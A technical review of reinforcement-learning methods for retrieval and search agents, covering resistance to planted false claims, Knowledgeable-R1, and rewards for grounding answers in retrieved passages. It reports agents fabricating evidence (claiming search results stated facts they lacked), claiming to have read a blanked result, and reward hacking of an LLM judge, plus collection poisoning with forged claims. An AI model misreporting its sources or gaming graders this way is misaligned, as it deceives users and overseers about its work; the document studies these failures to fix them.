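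In one experiment, researchers added eight paraphrased copies of either a true or a false claim to the collection and left the evidence for the right answer in place. Accuracy for three untrained Qwen models and Search-R1 was 17–26% before the change, 48–57% with the true claim and 5–9% with the false one. Search-R1 also searched less in both cases, about 1.9 times per question instead of 2.5. The agents mostly accepted whichever claim they met. The true and false claims were worded the same way, so there was little in a claim itself to judge, and an agent could only do better by searching further or using its memory.

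### A memorised label?

Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a trained agent appears to have answered from memorized knowledge that contradicted its document. The agent, MemAgent, reads a long text in segments and keeps running notes, which it learned to update through reinforcement learning. It was asked which filmmaker was known for animation, Lev Yilmaz or Pamela B. Green. Zhang and colleagues report that the document had "Lev Yilmaz" but the reference answer was "Levni Yilmaz", which they consider a typo. MemAgent answered "Levni Yilmaz" and got credit, while Zhang and colleagues' own system, ConvMem, which uses an untrained model, answered "Lev Yilmaz" and got none.

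If MemAgent had memorised the label, the reward would have favoured a model that ignored the text over one that read it correctly. But the evidence for memorisation is weak, because the agent could have read the full name in a part of the document that Zhang and colleagues don't quote. They quote only the short name, but Levni is the filmmaker's real first name, not a typo in the label, and a biographical article about him would probably mention it.

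Another example from Zhang and colleagues has a similar problem. The question was which other writers Ellie Goulding worked with on her album *Delirium*. One document named three co-writers of one song, and another named the same three plus two more for a second song. The reference answer listed only the first three. Trained models consistently gave that answer, while untrained ones tended to list more names. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, but the trained models could also have learned that the expected answers are short, or picked the names that appeared in both documents.

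Zhang and colleagues' overall scores are more informative. Averaged over six document lengths, reinforcement learning raised MemAgent's exact-match score from 43.5% to 56.5% on HotpotQA, the kind of question it had trained on, and from 42.8% to 47.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which it hadn't trained on. Much of the benefit was therefore specific to the kind of question used in training. The trained agent still did better than the untrained one on the new questions, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the result when they say that performance collapses there. Training often helps less on unfamiliar questions, and memorised answers are only one possible reason.

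### Varied training data as a remedy

None of this means that an outcome reward can't teach judgement. In the illustrative table, judgement earned 25 points more than either shortcut when both sources were right half the time. A trainer who controls the passages can create such conditions on purpose. Yang and colleagues go further by changing the collection in several ways, so that each shortcut fails in at least one of them:

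| Change to the collection | Correct response | Shortcut that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Add copies of a false claim | Keep the original answer | Repeat the most common answer |
| Add copies of a true claim or of the main passage | Keep the original answer | Reject whatever answer is repeated |
| Edit the main passage to state a new answer | Give the new answer | Answer from memory |
| Delete the evidence | Abstain | Always answer |

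One argument is that an agent can't tell whether a claim is true from its wording or the number of copies, so it has to check claims against the main passage to succeed in every version. This is a good argument against any shortcut that ignores the main passage's contents. Whether training produces this checking depends on the mix of versions as well as their variety.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, 40% of the altered collections contained planted false claims and 15% contained planted true ones. When a collection had a short unsupported claim, the claim was therefore false almost three times in four, and the agent could learn that such claims are usually false. The results are consistent with some learning of this kind. Eight copies of a true claim raised the untrained Qwen2.5-7B model's accuracy by 35 points on one set of questions and 24 on the other, but raised the trained agent's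 by only 18 and 15. The trained agent had become less willing to accept such claims even when they were true. It had also learned to look further. With eight copies of a false claim, it found the main passage for about a quarter of the questions, compared with 7% for the untrained model.

Training on edited passages also limits what the agent can learn about whether a passage is true. Yang and colleagues reward it for following the main passage even after they have replaced a true answer with a false one. This is necessary to stop the agent from relying on memory, but it teaches the agent to find the most authoritative page in the collection and follow it. An agent that had learned this perfectly would still follow a forged page that resembled the main source.

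## Rewarding the model for keeping a correct answer from memory

A model can't always tell a good forgery from a real page, but it may not need to if it already knows the answer. In *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, Lin, Wen and colleagues describe Knowledgeable-R1, a training method they built on this idea. It rewards a model for keeping its own answer when the retrieved passage is wrong. Every question comes with a fixed set of passages, so the model doesn't search.

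GRPO alone can't teach the model to keep a correct answer from memory on questions where a false passage misleads it in every attempt. Knowledgeable-R1 also samples answers without the passage, so training includes answers from memory that the model might never give with the passage in its prompt.

### Two sets of answers, three objectives

For each question, training goes through three steps:

1. The model answers several times without the passage.
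2. The model answers several times with the passage.
3. The program takes the answers from the first step, adds the passage to the input, and calculates how probable the model now finds each of their tokens.

The third step measures the probability of an answer without generating new text. For example, it measures how likely the model is to write "86 billion" neurons, the number it remembers, after reading a passage that says 97 billion. The update can then raise or lower that probability.

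The program scores each answer by exact match and calculates two advantages, GRPO's usual one (local) and a second one that compares all the answers (global):

- local advantage = (reward − mean of the answer's own set) / standard deviation of that set
- global advantage = (reward − mean of both sets) / standard deviation of both sets

The training objective adds three parts with equal weight:

| Part | Input | Answers it trains on | Advantage |
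|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Question | Written without the passage | Local |
| Reading | Question and passage | Written with the passage | Local + global |
| Resistance | Question and passage | Written without the passage | Global, reduced if negative |

The remembered answers include the reasoning that led to them, which the model wrote before it saw the passage. The resistance part therefore teaches the model to reason and answer as if the passage weren't there, rather than to explain what is wrong with it. After training, the model gets one prompt containing the question and the passage, with no instruction about which source to prefer.

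### The factor β

Passages are often right when memory is wrong, so answers from memory tend to earn less. Lin and colleagues worried that the resulting penalties would drive memory answers out altogether. In the resistance part, they therefore multiply every negative advantage by a factor β between 0.01 and 1, and leave positive advantages unchanged. The program recalculates β for each batch of questions:

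β = (*S*(reading) − *S*⁺) / *S*⁻, limited to the range from 0.01 to 1

Here *S*(reading) is the sum of the advantages of all answers written with the passage. *S*⁺ and *S*⁻ are the sums of the positive and negative advantages of the memory answers.

This formula has a simpler form. Local advantages add up to zero within each set, and global advantages add up to zero across the two sets, so *S*(reading) equals −(*S*⁺ + *S*⁻). Substituting this gives:

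β = 2 × *S*⁺ / |*S*⁻| − 1

β is 1 when the gains of the memory answers at least match their losses, and it reaches the lower limit when the gains are only about half the losses. It depends on totals for the whole batch, so it can't respond to the content of any one passage.

When the model trained on multi-step questions with equal numbers of right and wrong passages, β fell from 0.23 to 0.01 by the eighth step. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training had quickly identified the passages as unreliable. But the formula implies that answers from memory received much lower rewards than answers written with a passage. This is unsurprising, since the untrained model answered about 25% of these questions from memory and about 37% with the mixed passages.

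### One question worked by hand

Suppose the model answers the question about neurons in the human brain four times from memory and four times with the false passage. From memory, it gives the correct 86 billion three times and the older estimate of 100 billion once. With the passage, it copies 97 billion every time.

The four memory answers have a mean reward of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. All eight answers together have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48.

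| Part | Answer | Reward | Local | Global | Advantage used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | "86 billion" (three times) | 1 | +0.58 | | +0.58 |
| Recall | "100 billion" (once) | 0 | −1.73 | | −1.73 |
| Reading | "97 billion" (four times) | 0 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Resistance | "86 billion" (three times) | 1 | | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Resistance | "100 billion" (once) | 0 | | −0.77 | −0.77 × β |

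The local advantages of the four copied answers are zero, but the comparison with the memory answers gives each an advantage of −0.77, so the update discourages copying. The update also makes "86 billion" more likely when the false passage is present.

Suppose that for a second question the passage is right in all four attempts and memory is wrong in all four. Each passage answer has a global advantage of +1 and each memory answer has −1. In a batch of these two questions, *S*⁺ is 3.87 and *S*⁻ is −4.77, so β is 0.62. Adding another question like the second lowers *S*⁻ to −8.77 and β to 0.01. Each wrong memory answer to those questions then counts as −0.01 instead of −1. The model still learns to use the correct passages, but the resistance part hardly discourages wrong answers from memory.

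### ConFiQA, a test with two opposite uses

The main tests use ConFiQA, which *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced to measure whether models follow the text they receive. Bi and colleagues chose 5,042 popular Wikipedia subjects, so that models would probably know the facts, and collected 30,295 facts about them from Wikidata, using 41 relations such as citizenship and head of state. GPT-4 wrote a description containing each fact, and a program then replaced the true detail with a false one of the same type.

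ConFiQA has three sets of 6,000 questions each. Each question in the QA set requires one fact, while questions in the other two sets require a chain of two to four facts. The passages contain a false version of one link in the MR set (multi-hop reasoning) and of every link in the MC set (multi-conflicts). One MC question asks who is the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the original facts, Moore is a citizen of the United Kingdom, whose head of state is Charles III. In the altered passages, Moore is American and the president of the United States is the Bosnian politician Željko Komšić.

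Bi and colleagues wanted models to accept new information and follow users' instructions, so they counted the passage's false answer, "Željko Komšić", as correct. Training models to prefer such answers raised the share of single-step questions on which Qwen2-7B gave the passage's false answer from 24.0% to 74.3%. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) still draws on ConFiQA to test faithfulness to the supplied text. Lin and colleagues reversed the scoring, so a model given the false passages has to give the true answer, "Charles III".

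### Results with right and wrong passages

These are the exact-match percentages for Qwen2.5-7B. Half of the passages in training were wrong.

| | QA, right passages | QA, wrong | MR, right | MR, wrong | MC, right | MC, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no passages | 31.67 | 32.31 | 27.72 | 25.93 | 24.66 | 25.82 |
| Untrained, with passages | 74.35 | 11.31 | 65.68 | 13.47 | 66.39 | 8.06 |
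| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.70 | 21.97 | 71.95 | 24.92 | 77.70 | 21.05 |
| GRPO | 80.03 | 26.01 | 77.56 | 26.94 | 77.36 | 19.74 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 80.90 | 29.40 | 75.08 | 43.94 | 75.51 | 37.34 |

With wrong passages, Knowledgeable-R1 beat GRPO by about 17 points on both multi-step sets but by only 3.4 points on single-step questions, where it also scored below the 32.31% that the untrained model achieved without passages. The comparison with GRPO is fair in one important respect, since both methods made 32 attempts per question, which Knowledgeable-R1 split between the two conditions. Knowledgeable-R1 took about 24% longer to train.

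The untrained model scored very low partly because of how the researchers prompted it and graded its answers. Bi and colleagues found that the older Qwen2-7B gave the true answer to 43.3% of single-step questions despite the false passage, but they accepted alternative names and didn't require an exact match.

The multi-step results show a small loss of accuracy when passages are right, contrary to the abstract's claim of no loss. On the MR set, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 2.5 points below GRPO with right passages and 17.0 points above it with wrong ones, so it is more accurate overall only if more than about 13% of passages are wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, the threshold is about 24%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, had the largest loss, scoring 59.80% on the MC set with right passages, compared with 70.61% for GRPO.

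Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing the weight of the reading part. Doubling that weight raised accuracy on the MC set to 78.04% when the passages were right, slightly above GRPO, but lowered accuracy from 37.34% to 32.73% when the passages were wrong.

Results were mixed when the passages contradicted one another. Knowledgeable-R1 beat GRPO by 1.0 point with Qwen2.5-7B and trailed it by 2.9 with Llama-3.1-8B.

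Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Knowledgeable-R1 with newer models on six ordinary question sets in *SPARK*, a paper on a competing method. Knowledgeable-R1 raised the average F1 score of Qwen3-8B only from 75.08 to 75.37, but raised that of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B from 56.02 to 62.13. The researchers also tested it on ConFiQA, apparently with Bi and colleagues' scoring. On ConFiQA's single-step questions, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 27.17% to 19.42%. If the scoring counted the passage's false answer as right, this drop may reflect the resistance to false passages that the method aims for.

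### The four cases

Lin and colleagues also divided the questions by whether the untrained model's memory and the passage were right. They then removed parts of the method one at a time. Their column heading names the MR set, but the figures reproduce the overall scores for the MC set:

| Version | Both right | Only memory right | Only passage right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 95.21 | 79.62 | 69.06 | 22.62 |
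| No recall part | 95.89 | 75.80 | 69.06 | 21.51 |
| Reading part without local advantage | 96.58 | 82.80 | 66.82 | 18.63 |
| Reading part without global advantage | 93.15 | 66.88 | 71.75 | 14.41 |
| No adaptive β | 93.15 | 52.23 | 72.65 | 10.20 |
| GRPO | 93.15 | 46.50 | 72.20 | 10.42 |

Most of the gain on questions where only the model's memory was right depends on adaptive β. Without it, accuracy on these questions falls from 79.62% to 52.23%, not far above GRPO's. On single-step questions of this kind, the version without adaptive β scored 53.50%, well below GRPO's 62.50%.

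Adapting β seems to matter less than the small value it settles on. Average accuracy on the MC set was 56.43% with adaptive β, 56.03% with β fixed at 0.01, and 48.05% with β fixed at 1. On single-step questions, the adaptive version scored 2.0 points higher than the version fixed at 0.01. In practice, the method mostly works by fully rewarding correct answers from memory and almost ignoring wrong ones.

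The middle two columns show that the trained model uses some information about the individual case rather than simply preferring one source. If a model followed passages at random, its scores in these columns could add up to at most 100%, but Knowledgeable-R1's add up to 149% and GRPO's to 119%. The information could come from the passage or from the model's confidence in its own memory.

The results in the last column are harder to explain as keeping a correct answer, because neither memory nor the passages gave one. Knowledgeable-R1 correctly answered 125 of the 157 questions on which only memory was right, and 102 of the 451 on which both were wrong. So about 45% of its correct answers with wrong passages were ones the untrained model had not given from memory.

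### A "genuine decision boundary"?

To check whether the model had only learned the base rate of wrong passages, Lin and colleagues trained models with fewer of them and tested the results on the MR set:

| Wrong passages in training | GRPO, right passages | Knowledgeable-R1, right passages | GRPO, wrong passages | Knowledgeable-R1, wrong passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.60 | 72.11 | 14.31 | 17.34 |
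| 25% | 74.92 | 73.76 | 20.03 | 29.29 |
| 50% | 77.56 | 75.08 | 26.94 | 43.94 |

They conclude from the first row that the model learns a "genuine decision boundary" rather than the share of wrong passages in the data, and that a few false passages are enough to teach it.

The first row is weak evidence for this. The percentages are consistent with a test of 594 questions, so the model's lead over GRPO is 18 questions, which could be chance. The model also scored only 17.34%, much lower than the 25.93% the untrained model scored without any passages. In a collection where 1% of passages were wrong, it would have scored about 1.4 points below GRPO overall, because it was less accurate with correct passages.

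The rise from 17.34% to 43.94% shows that resistance to wrong passages depends heavily on the training mix. The model seems to have become better at telling right passages from wrong ones, rather than relying less on all passages, because its accuracy with right passages rose by three points as the share of wrong ones grew. It also seems to have needed many wrong passages to learn this. If a few had been enough, the rest would have added much less.

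The incentive in the first row was also tiny. Memory was right on 26% of questions and passages were wrong on 1%, so by the previous section's arithmetic for the three policies, perfect judgement adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to the average reward.

The number of false passages may matter more than their share. The test sets take 1,200 of the 6,000 questions in each part of ConFiQA, so 1% of the remaining 4,800 is at most about 48 questions. The untrained model would answer roughly a dozen of them correctly from memory. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied how many successes a model needs before it learns a rare but correct action. They trained small language models from scratch on puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key, usually opens a chest but sometimes permanently stops working, so the model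 has to switch to another tool.

Whether a training run learned to switch depended on how many groups of attempts contained at least one successful switch. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning it. When the games used to train the original models showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. With four to eight times as much reinforcement learning, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level did. The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle and can't be applied to retrieval, and Knowledgeable-R1 has an advantage because it collects memory answers separately. But the finding suggests a test that holds the number of false passages constant and varies their share by adding true ones, since the published results change both at once.

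### Why the trained model beats its original memory

On the MR set with wrong passages, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 43.94%, while the untrained model scored 25.93% without passages. Keeping all of the untrained model's correct answers would only match its score, so Knowledgeable-R1 must also have correctly answered questions that the untrained model got wrong.

Without passages, the trained model answered 36.70% of the same questions correctly, up 10.8 points. The GRPO model reached 31.48%, although it was trained only with passages. Some of this improvement may come from learning the expected form of an answer, which matters when scoring requires an exact match.

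Reinforcement learning can also make stored facts easier to recall. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen3-8B on rare facts that the model couldn't recall, then tested the model on common facts that it had also failed to recall in three attempts. The two sets used different relations, so the model couldn't reuse what it had learned about one type of fact. Accuracy on the common facts rose from 0% to 10.1%, compared with 0.96% after supervised fine-tuning on the same training facts.

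Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to generating new attempts with the current model throughout training. A version of GRPO that reused attempts generated at the start of training reached only 3.37%. They argue that models learn to reach a fact by first recalling related ones. For example, when asked about a medical procedure code, a reasoning model recalled the chapter and the range of codes before the procedure itself. In a separate comparison with 20 questions per level, a reasoning model outperformed a standard one only when the path to the answer was long enough.

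The recall part of Knowledgeable-R1 is trained in nearly the same way as the successful version of GRPO. The results are also consistent with training helping the model chain facts together, since the trained model beat the original model's answers from memory on both multi-step question sets but not on single-step questions.

Better recall explains 10.8 of the 18 points on the MR set. The other 7.2 are the amount by which the trained model did better with wrong passages than with none, and they may come from true facts in those passages, since only one link in each MR chain is false. If the passages state Bobby Moore's citizenship correctly and falsify only the head of state, the model can read the first fact and recall the second. This help should disappear on the MC set, where every link is false. There the trained model beat the original model's memory by 11.5 points, close to the 10.8-point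 gain from recall on the MR set. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because Lin and colleagues don't report the trained model's accuracy without passages on the MC set.

The models were trained on other questions from the same datasets used to test them, and the same facts recur across ConFiQA questions. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to select altered MR examples that are consistent with one another, allowing only one value for each combination of subject and relation. At most 356 examples from an evaluation set of apparently 1,000 could satisfy that rule. A model rewarded for recalling the British head of state in a training question can therefore use the same fact in a test question.

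Llama-3.1-8B's results make this more plausible. On the MR set with wrong passages, supervised fine-tuning reached 42.59% and GRPO 41.58%, both about 15 points above the 27.10% the untrained model scored from memory. Knowledgeable-R1 reached 55.39%. Much of its improvement over memory therefore came from training on these data, whatever the method. With Qwen, however, supervised fine-tuning scored slightly below the untrained model's memory result, so overlap doesn't guarantee a gain.

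The paper includes two test sets that the models hadn't trained on, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. With Qwen2.5-7B, Knowledgeable-R1 beat GRPO by 3.6 points on the first and 0.3 on the second. But those questions come with a mix of useful and distracting passages, so they don't test whether resistance to false claims carries over to new material.

A program made the passages false by swapping names, but left most of the surrounding description intact. A text about an American Bobby Moore may still describe an English footballer's career. After thousands of examples, a model could learn to notice such mismatches, as it could with the garbled passages in TRACE's tests. This would help explain why training on more false passages improved resistance to them without reducing the use of correct ones. It would also explain why raising the number of false passages from one to eight lowered Knowledgeable-R1's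 accuracy only from 43.94% to 40.07%.

Recall has the strongest direct evidence because the researchers tested the trained model without passages. But that test can't distinguish better recall of facts the model already stored from new facts it learned in training. A researcher could separate the two by splitting ConFiQA so that no subject or relation appears in both training and test questions. Using fluent false passages written from scratch, instead of passages with swapped names, would show how much the model relies on clues left by the swaps.

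### When memory is outdated

This helps only if the model's memory is correct. Lin and colleagues recognise that passages are often more current than memory, for example when a country changes its capital, and this is one reason passage answers receive both advantages. But the extra advantage applies to every passage, whatever its date, and none of the tests pairs an outdated memory with a newer, correct passage.

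The closest evidence comes from questions where the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong. On the MC set, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 69.06% of them correctly, compared with 72.20% for GRPO, and on single-step questions it scored slightly higher than GRPO, 73.05% to 72.04%. So the model usually follows the passage in such cases. In many of them, though, its memory may have supplied only a weak guess, whereas an outdated fact can be one that the model saw thousands of times in training and recalls with confidence.

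In ConFiQA, a passage that contradicts a well-known fact is nearly always false, so a model gets more reward for rejecting it. That habit would also lead it to reject passages that report real changes. When Bi and colleagues published ConFiQA in December 2024, they correctly recorded Joe Biden as the head of state of the United States, but a passage written since January 2025 would name Donald Trump. If a trainer paired that passage with the old reference answer, the model would be rewarded for answering "Joe Biden" and would lose that reward if it believed the passage. Even with a current reference answer, the low β adds to the problem, because the resistance part applies only 1% of the usual penalty to an outdated answer. The reading part still penalises such an answer in full if the model gives it with the passage in view.

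Zhang and colleagues warn that better access to memory may also bring up more outdated facts. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles, however, reinforcement learning made models more willing to abandon a familiar rule when the evidence justified it. For a rule that changed 5% of the time, training raised the share of probability that the models put on the new tool after two failures from 56% to 77%. After a single failure, which was more likely to be bad luck, that share fell from 22% to 10%. These models had seen rules change throughout their training and could test a rule by trying it again. A retrieval model would need comparable practice, with facts that changed after its original training, passages that report the change, and up-to-date reference answers.

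## Rewarding the model for relying on what it retrieved

A model that has memorized the wrong head of state can correct itself only if it uses the newer passage it retrieved. A reward for the final answer doesn't require the model to use the passage, because the same answer from memory earns the same reward. Researchers have therefore designed rewards for relying on the retrieved text, which is the opposite of what Knowledgeable-R1 encourages.

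### Searching without using the results

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured how well trained search agents use what they find. They took the published versions of Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA, another agent trained with outcome rewards. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read each set of retrieved passages together with the reasoning that followed. It decided whether the reasoning drew on the passages and agreed with them. The table shows how often agents with seven billion weights passed this check, next to their exact-match accuracy:

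| Agent | Natural Questions: accuracy | Natural Questions: uses passages | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: uses passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSearch | 39.6% | 70.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% |
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 68.5% | 43.3% | 56.4% |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 48.8% | 24.1% | 43.6% | 23.6% |
| DeSA | 46.8% | 25.5% | 42.4% | 16.0% |

On HotpotQA, the four agents' accuracy differs by only three points, but the share of reasoning that uses the retrieved passages ranges from 16% to 59%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent uses its search results. Search-R1's queries on Natural Questions matched its stated needs 93.5% of the time, so the weakness comes after the search.

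Failing the check doesn't always mean that an agent answered from memory, because the judge saw only what the agent wrote. When Xu and colleagues read attempts by Search-R1 with the format reward, they found that it often issued another query without commenting on the passages it had read. It tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer.

A more direct test is to change the search results and see whether the agent notices. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the text of a result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, an agent trained on the live web with rewards for format and correct answers, wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next step. The researchers describe this pattern as consistent across questions, but they give only one example and don't report how often it occurred.

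They call the problem tool-call hacking. An agent does this when it earns a high training reward for well-formed tool calls and correct answers while its reasoning and actions don't depend on what the tools return. They also treat overuse of a single tool as a sign of it, which they measure with the entropy of the agent's tool calls:

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *K*

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool *i*, and *K* is the number of tools. The entropy is 1 if the agent uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. When Ma and colleagues trained DeepResearcher with a third tool, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. If the rest went to the new tool, the entropy is about 0.22. Entropy is weaker evidence than the test with the blanked result, since an agent could use web search every time and still read the results carefully.

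### Fabricated evidence

An agent can also claim to have found something that its search didn't return. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt in which Search-R1 was asked where the United States and France signed the Louisiana Purchase. The search returned three documents about the purchase's background, dates and ratification. None named the place, but the agent wrote that it knew from the search results that the signing took place in Paris. Paris is correct, so an outcome reward would have given the attempt full credit.

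The researchers call this evidence fabrication. To measure it, they had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether the reasoning or the answer depended on facts in the retrieved text, regardless of whether the answer was right. It assessed attempts at all 51,713 test questions from seven question sets, and the researchers averaged four runs. They checked 200 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 197.

Search-R1 fabricated evidence in 16.0% of its attempts. The rate was 13.4% for IKEA, which learns to balance memory and search, and 11.1% for AutoRefine, which gets an extra reward for making good use of retrieved documents. For SOAR, the researchers' own method, it was about 4%.

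Huang and colleagues argue that outcome rewards reinforce fabrication because a lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer based on evidence. Their figures support this only in part. Search-R1 fabricated evidence in 7.57% of attempts with right answers and 24.14% of those with wrong ones. Together with the overall fabrication rate, these figures imply that about 23% of attempts with fabricated evidence ended with a right answer, compared with about 49% of all attempts. Fabrication therefore usually goes unrewarded, but it can still be the best option when a search has failed, since abstaining earns no reward.

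### Making the agent name its source

SOAR separates what the agent remembers from what it retrieves. Each time the agent writes a query, two things happen in parallel:

1. The search engine fetches three passages.
2. The same model, in a fresh context that contains only the query, lists a fixed number of relevant facts from memory.

The agent then sees both lists, labelled "internal" and "external". Before it answers, it has to declare which of the two its answer comes from. The reward is:

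reward = exact match + 0.2 × correct format + 0.1 × source match

The source match is 1 if the answer agrees with the list the agent named, and 0 otherwise. In the Louisiana example, an agent that declared "external" would lose this part of the reward because "Paris" wasn't in the passages. An agent that declared "internal" would keep it if it had listed Paris among its recalled facts. The agent is therefore rewarded for attributing its answer honestly, even if it relies on memory over the passages.

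The program checks the match by comparing strings. When Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 instead, average accuracy rose only from 41.6% to 41.9%, so they kept the cheaper method. But a string comparison doesn't show where the answer came from. If one of the passages had mentioned Paris for some other reason, an agent answering from memory could have declared "external" and earned the full reward.

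The researchers measured how much each part of the method reduced fabrication in the version with three billion weights:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7.57% | 24.14% | 16.08% |
| SOAR without the source-match reward | 2.75% | 10.79% | 6.75% |
| SOAR | 1.34% | 6.92% | 4.05% |

The first row isn't quite comparable with the others. The judge checked each attempt against its information block, which in SOAR also contains the facts the model recalled. If the judge saw the whole block, it would have counted an answer from memory as grounded in SOAR but as fabricated in Search-R1. The second and third rows don't have this problem because the agent listed its recalled facts in both. The fall from 6.75% to 4.05% is therefore the best estimate of the reward's effect.

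SOAR also made the agents more accurate. The seven-billion-parameter version averaged 44.8% over the seven sets, compared with 42.5% for AutoRefine, the best alternative. With the smaller model, SOAR averaged 33.3% on questions that require several facts. Removing the source-match reward lowered this to 31.9%, and also removing the list of remembered facts lowered it to 29.4%, so the list helped the agent more than the reward did.

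One of the researchers' examples shows how the lists can help. The question was which of two films came out first, and the initial search covered only one. Search-R1 made up a release date of 1978 for the other and answered wrongly. SOAR's agent identified the evidence as incomplete, searched again and found the release dates, 1992 and 2002.

### Checking each step of the reasoning

Xu and colleagues turned their test of search agents into a training method called VERITAS, with this reward:

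reward = exact match + 0.05 × *I* + 0.02 × *A*

*I* measures whether the agent's reasoning after a search follows from the passages, and *A* is 1 if the final answer appears in the last piece of reasoning. Using a large model to judge every step would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a smaller one, Qwen2.5-14B, to imitate the judgments of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The smaller model agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples.

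VERITAS builds on Search-R1 and got its best results with *I* alone. Average accuracy over seven datasets rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and three further training runs gave between 44.2% and 44.6%. The share of reasoning that followed from the passages rose from 60.8% to 69.7%. However, the smaller judge supplied both of these percentages as well as the training rewards, so some of the increase may come from the model learning to write reasoning that this judge accepts.

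When the researchers applied the reward from the start of training, the share of reasoning that passed the check rose further, to 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which the agent learns to satisfy the judge before it learns to answer well. They instead train with the outcome reward alone for the first pass through the data, then phase in the other rewards over half a pass. Raising either weight above 0.05 also lowered accuracy.

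### Removing the evidence to see what changes

A judge that compares reasoning with passages can't tell whether the agent would have written the same thing without them. The agent could choose an answer from memory and then describe a passage that happens to agree. Three other methods address this by altering or hiding the passages during training.

**Changing what the agent read.** In Proof-of-Use, every retrieved item has an identifier. After each tool call, the agent has to say whether the results were helpful and cite the identifiers of those it is using. The reward for a correctly formatted attempt is:

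reward = (citation + sensitivity + answer) / 3

- The citation score is +1 for a step whose verdict and identifiers are valid and consistent, and −1 otherwise, averaged over the steps.
- The sensitivity score measures how the probability of the verdict "helpful" changes when a program alters the results.
- The answer score is *α* × support + (1 − *α*) × correctness. Support measures how well the cited items back the answer, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The weight *α* falls as the agent's answers become more accurate.

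If the agent labeled a result helpful, the program replaces the cited items with text about something else. If the agent's probability of "helpful" then falls from 0.9 to 0.2, it receives a reward of 0.7. If the agent labeled the results unhelpful, the program replaces one item with relevant-looking text from a language model, and the reward increases with the rise in the agent's probability of "helpful". Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this text needn't be factual, so an agent can be rewarded for treating an invented passage as helpful.

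The sensitivity score also tests only the verdict. An agent could learn to call blank results unhelpful and still answer from memory, so the method needs the support score too. In the researchers' experiments, training without it was unstable and often collapsed.

Proof-of-Use did well on ordinary questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it answered 78.0% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly, compared with 67.4% for DeepResearcher with the same tools. On HotpotQA, the scores were 67.2% and 61.7%. The rewards may not explain the whole difference, because Proof-of-Use was first fine-tuned on demonstrations from GPT-5, whereas DeepResearcher was trained from scratch. However, fine-tuning alone reached only 41.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

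The Proof-of-Use agent was also harder to distract. Adding a useless tool lowered its score on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8. Like the test with the blanked result, this measures whether an agent can recognise useless material, but not whether it can recognise false material.

**Removing a supporting document.** Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, applied a similar test to the model's whole response. Their model receives a fixed set of documents and doesn't search. The training data identify the documents that support the correct answer. After the model has responded, the program removes one supporting document at a time and calculates how probable the same response would have been without it:

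*E* = log *p*(response, given all documents) − log *p*(response, given all documents except *d*)

Here *d* is the supporting document whose removal lowers the probability most. The reward is 0 if *E* is below a threshold and *E* / √*T* otherwise, where *T* is the number of tokens in the response.

Suppose a four-token response has a probability of 0.8 with the document and 0.02 without it. *E* is then log 40, or 3.69, and the reward is 1.84. If the response was already fairly likely without the document, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the reward is only 0.20. The reward is therefore largest when the document leads the model to a response it would rarely have given without it.

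Dividing by √*T* stops the model from inflating its reward by writing longer responses. Without this division, the model soon wrote repetitive responses that ran up to the maximum length. Dividing by *T* instead discouraged the model from writing longer responses at all, which slowed learning.

Tan and colleagues tested the document reward alone and combined with correctness. The combined version scales the document reward to between 0 and 1 within each group of attempts, then multiplies it by 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. Using written reasoning, Qwen3-8B averaged 85.0% over seven tests with the combined reward, compared with 83.6% with a reward based only on correctness.

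One of these tests, PRGB, uses placeholders so that the model can't answer from memory. Across two models, each with and without written reasoning, the document reward alone scored 0 to 3.6 points higher on PRGB than the correctness reward. The researchers say the advantage was more than three points in every comparison, but their results don't support this.

Training doesn't seem to have erased the model's memory. Its accuracy without documents stayed about the same during training and ended at 27.9%, compared with 83.8% with documents.

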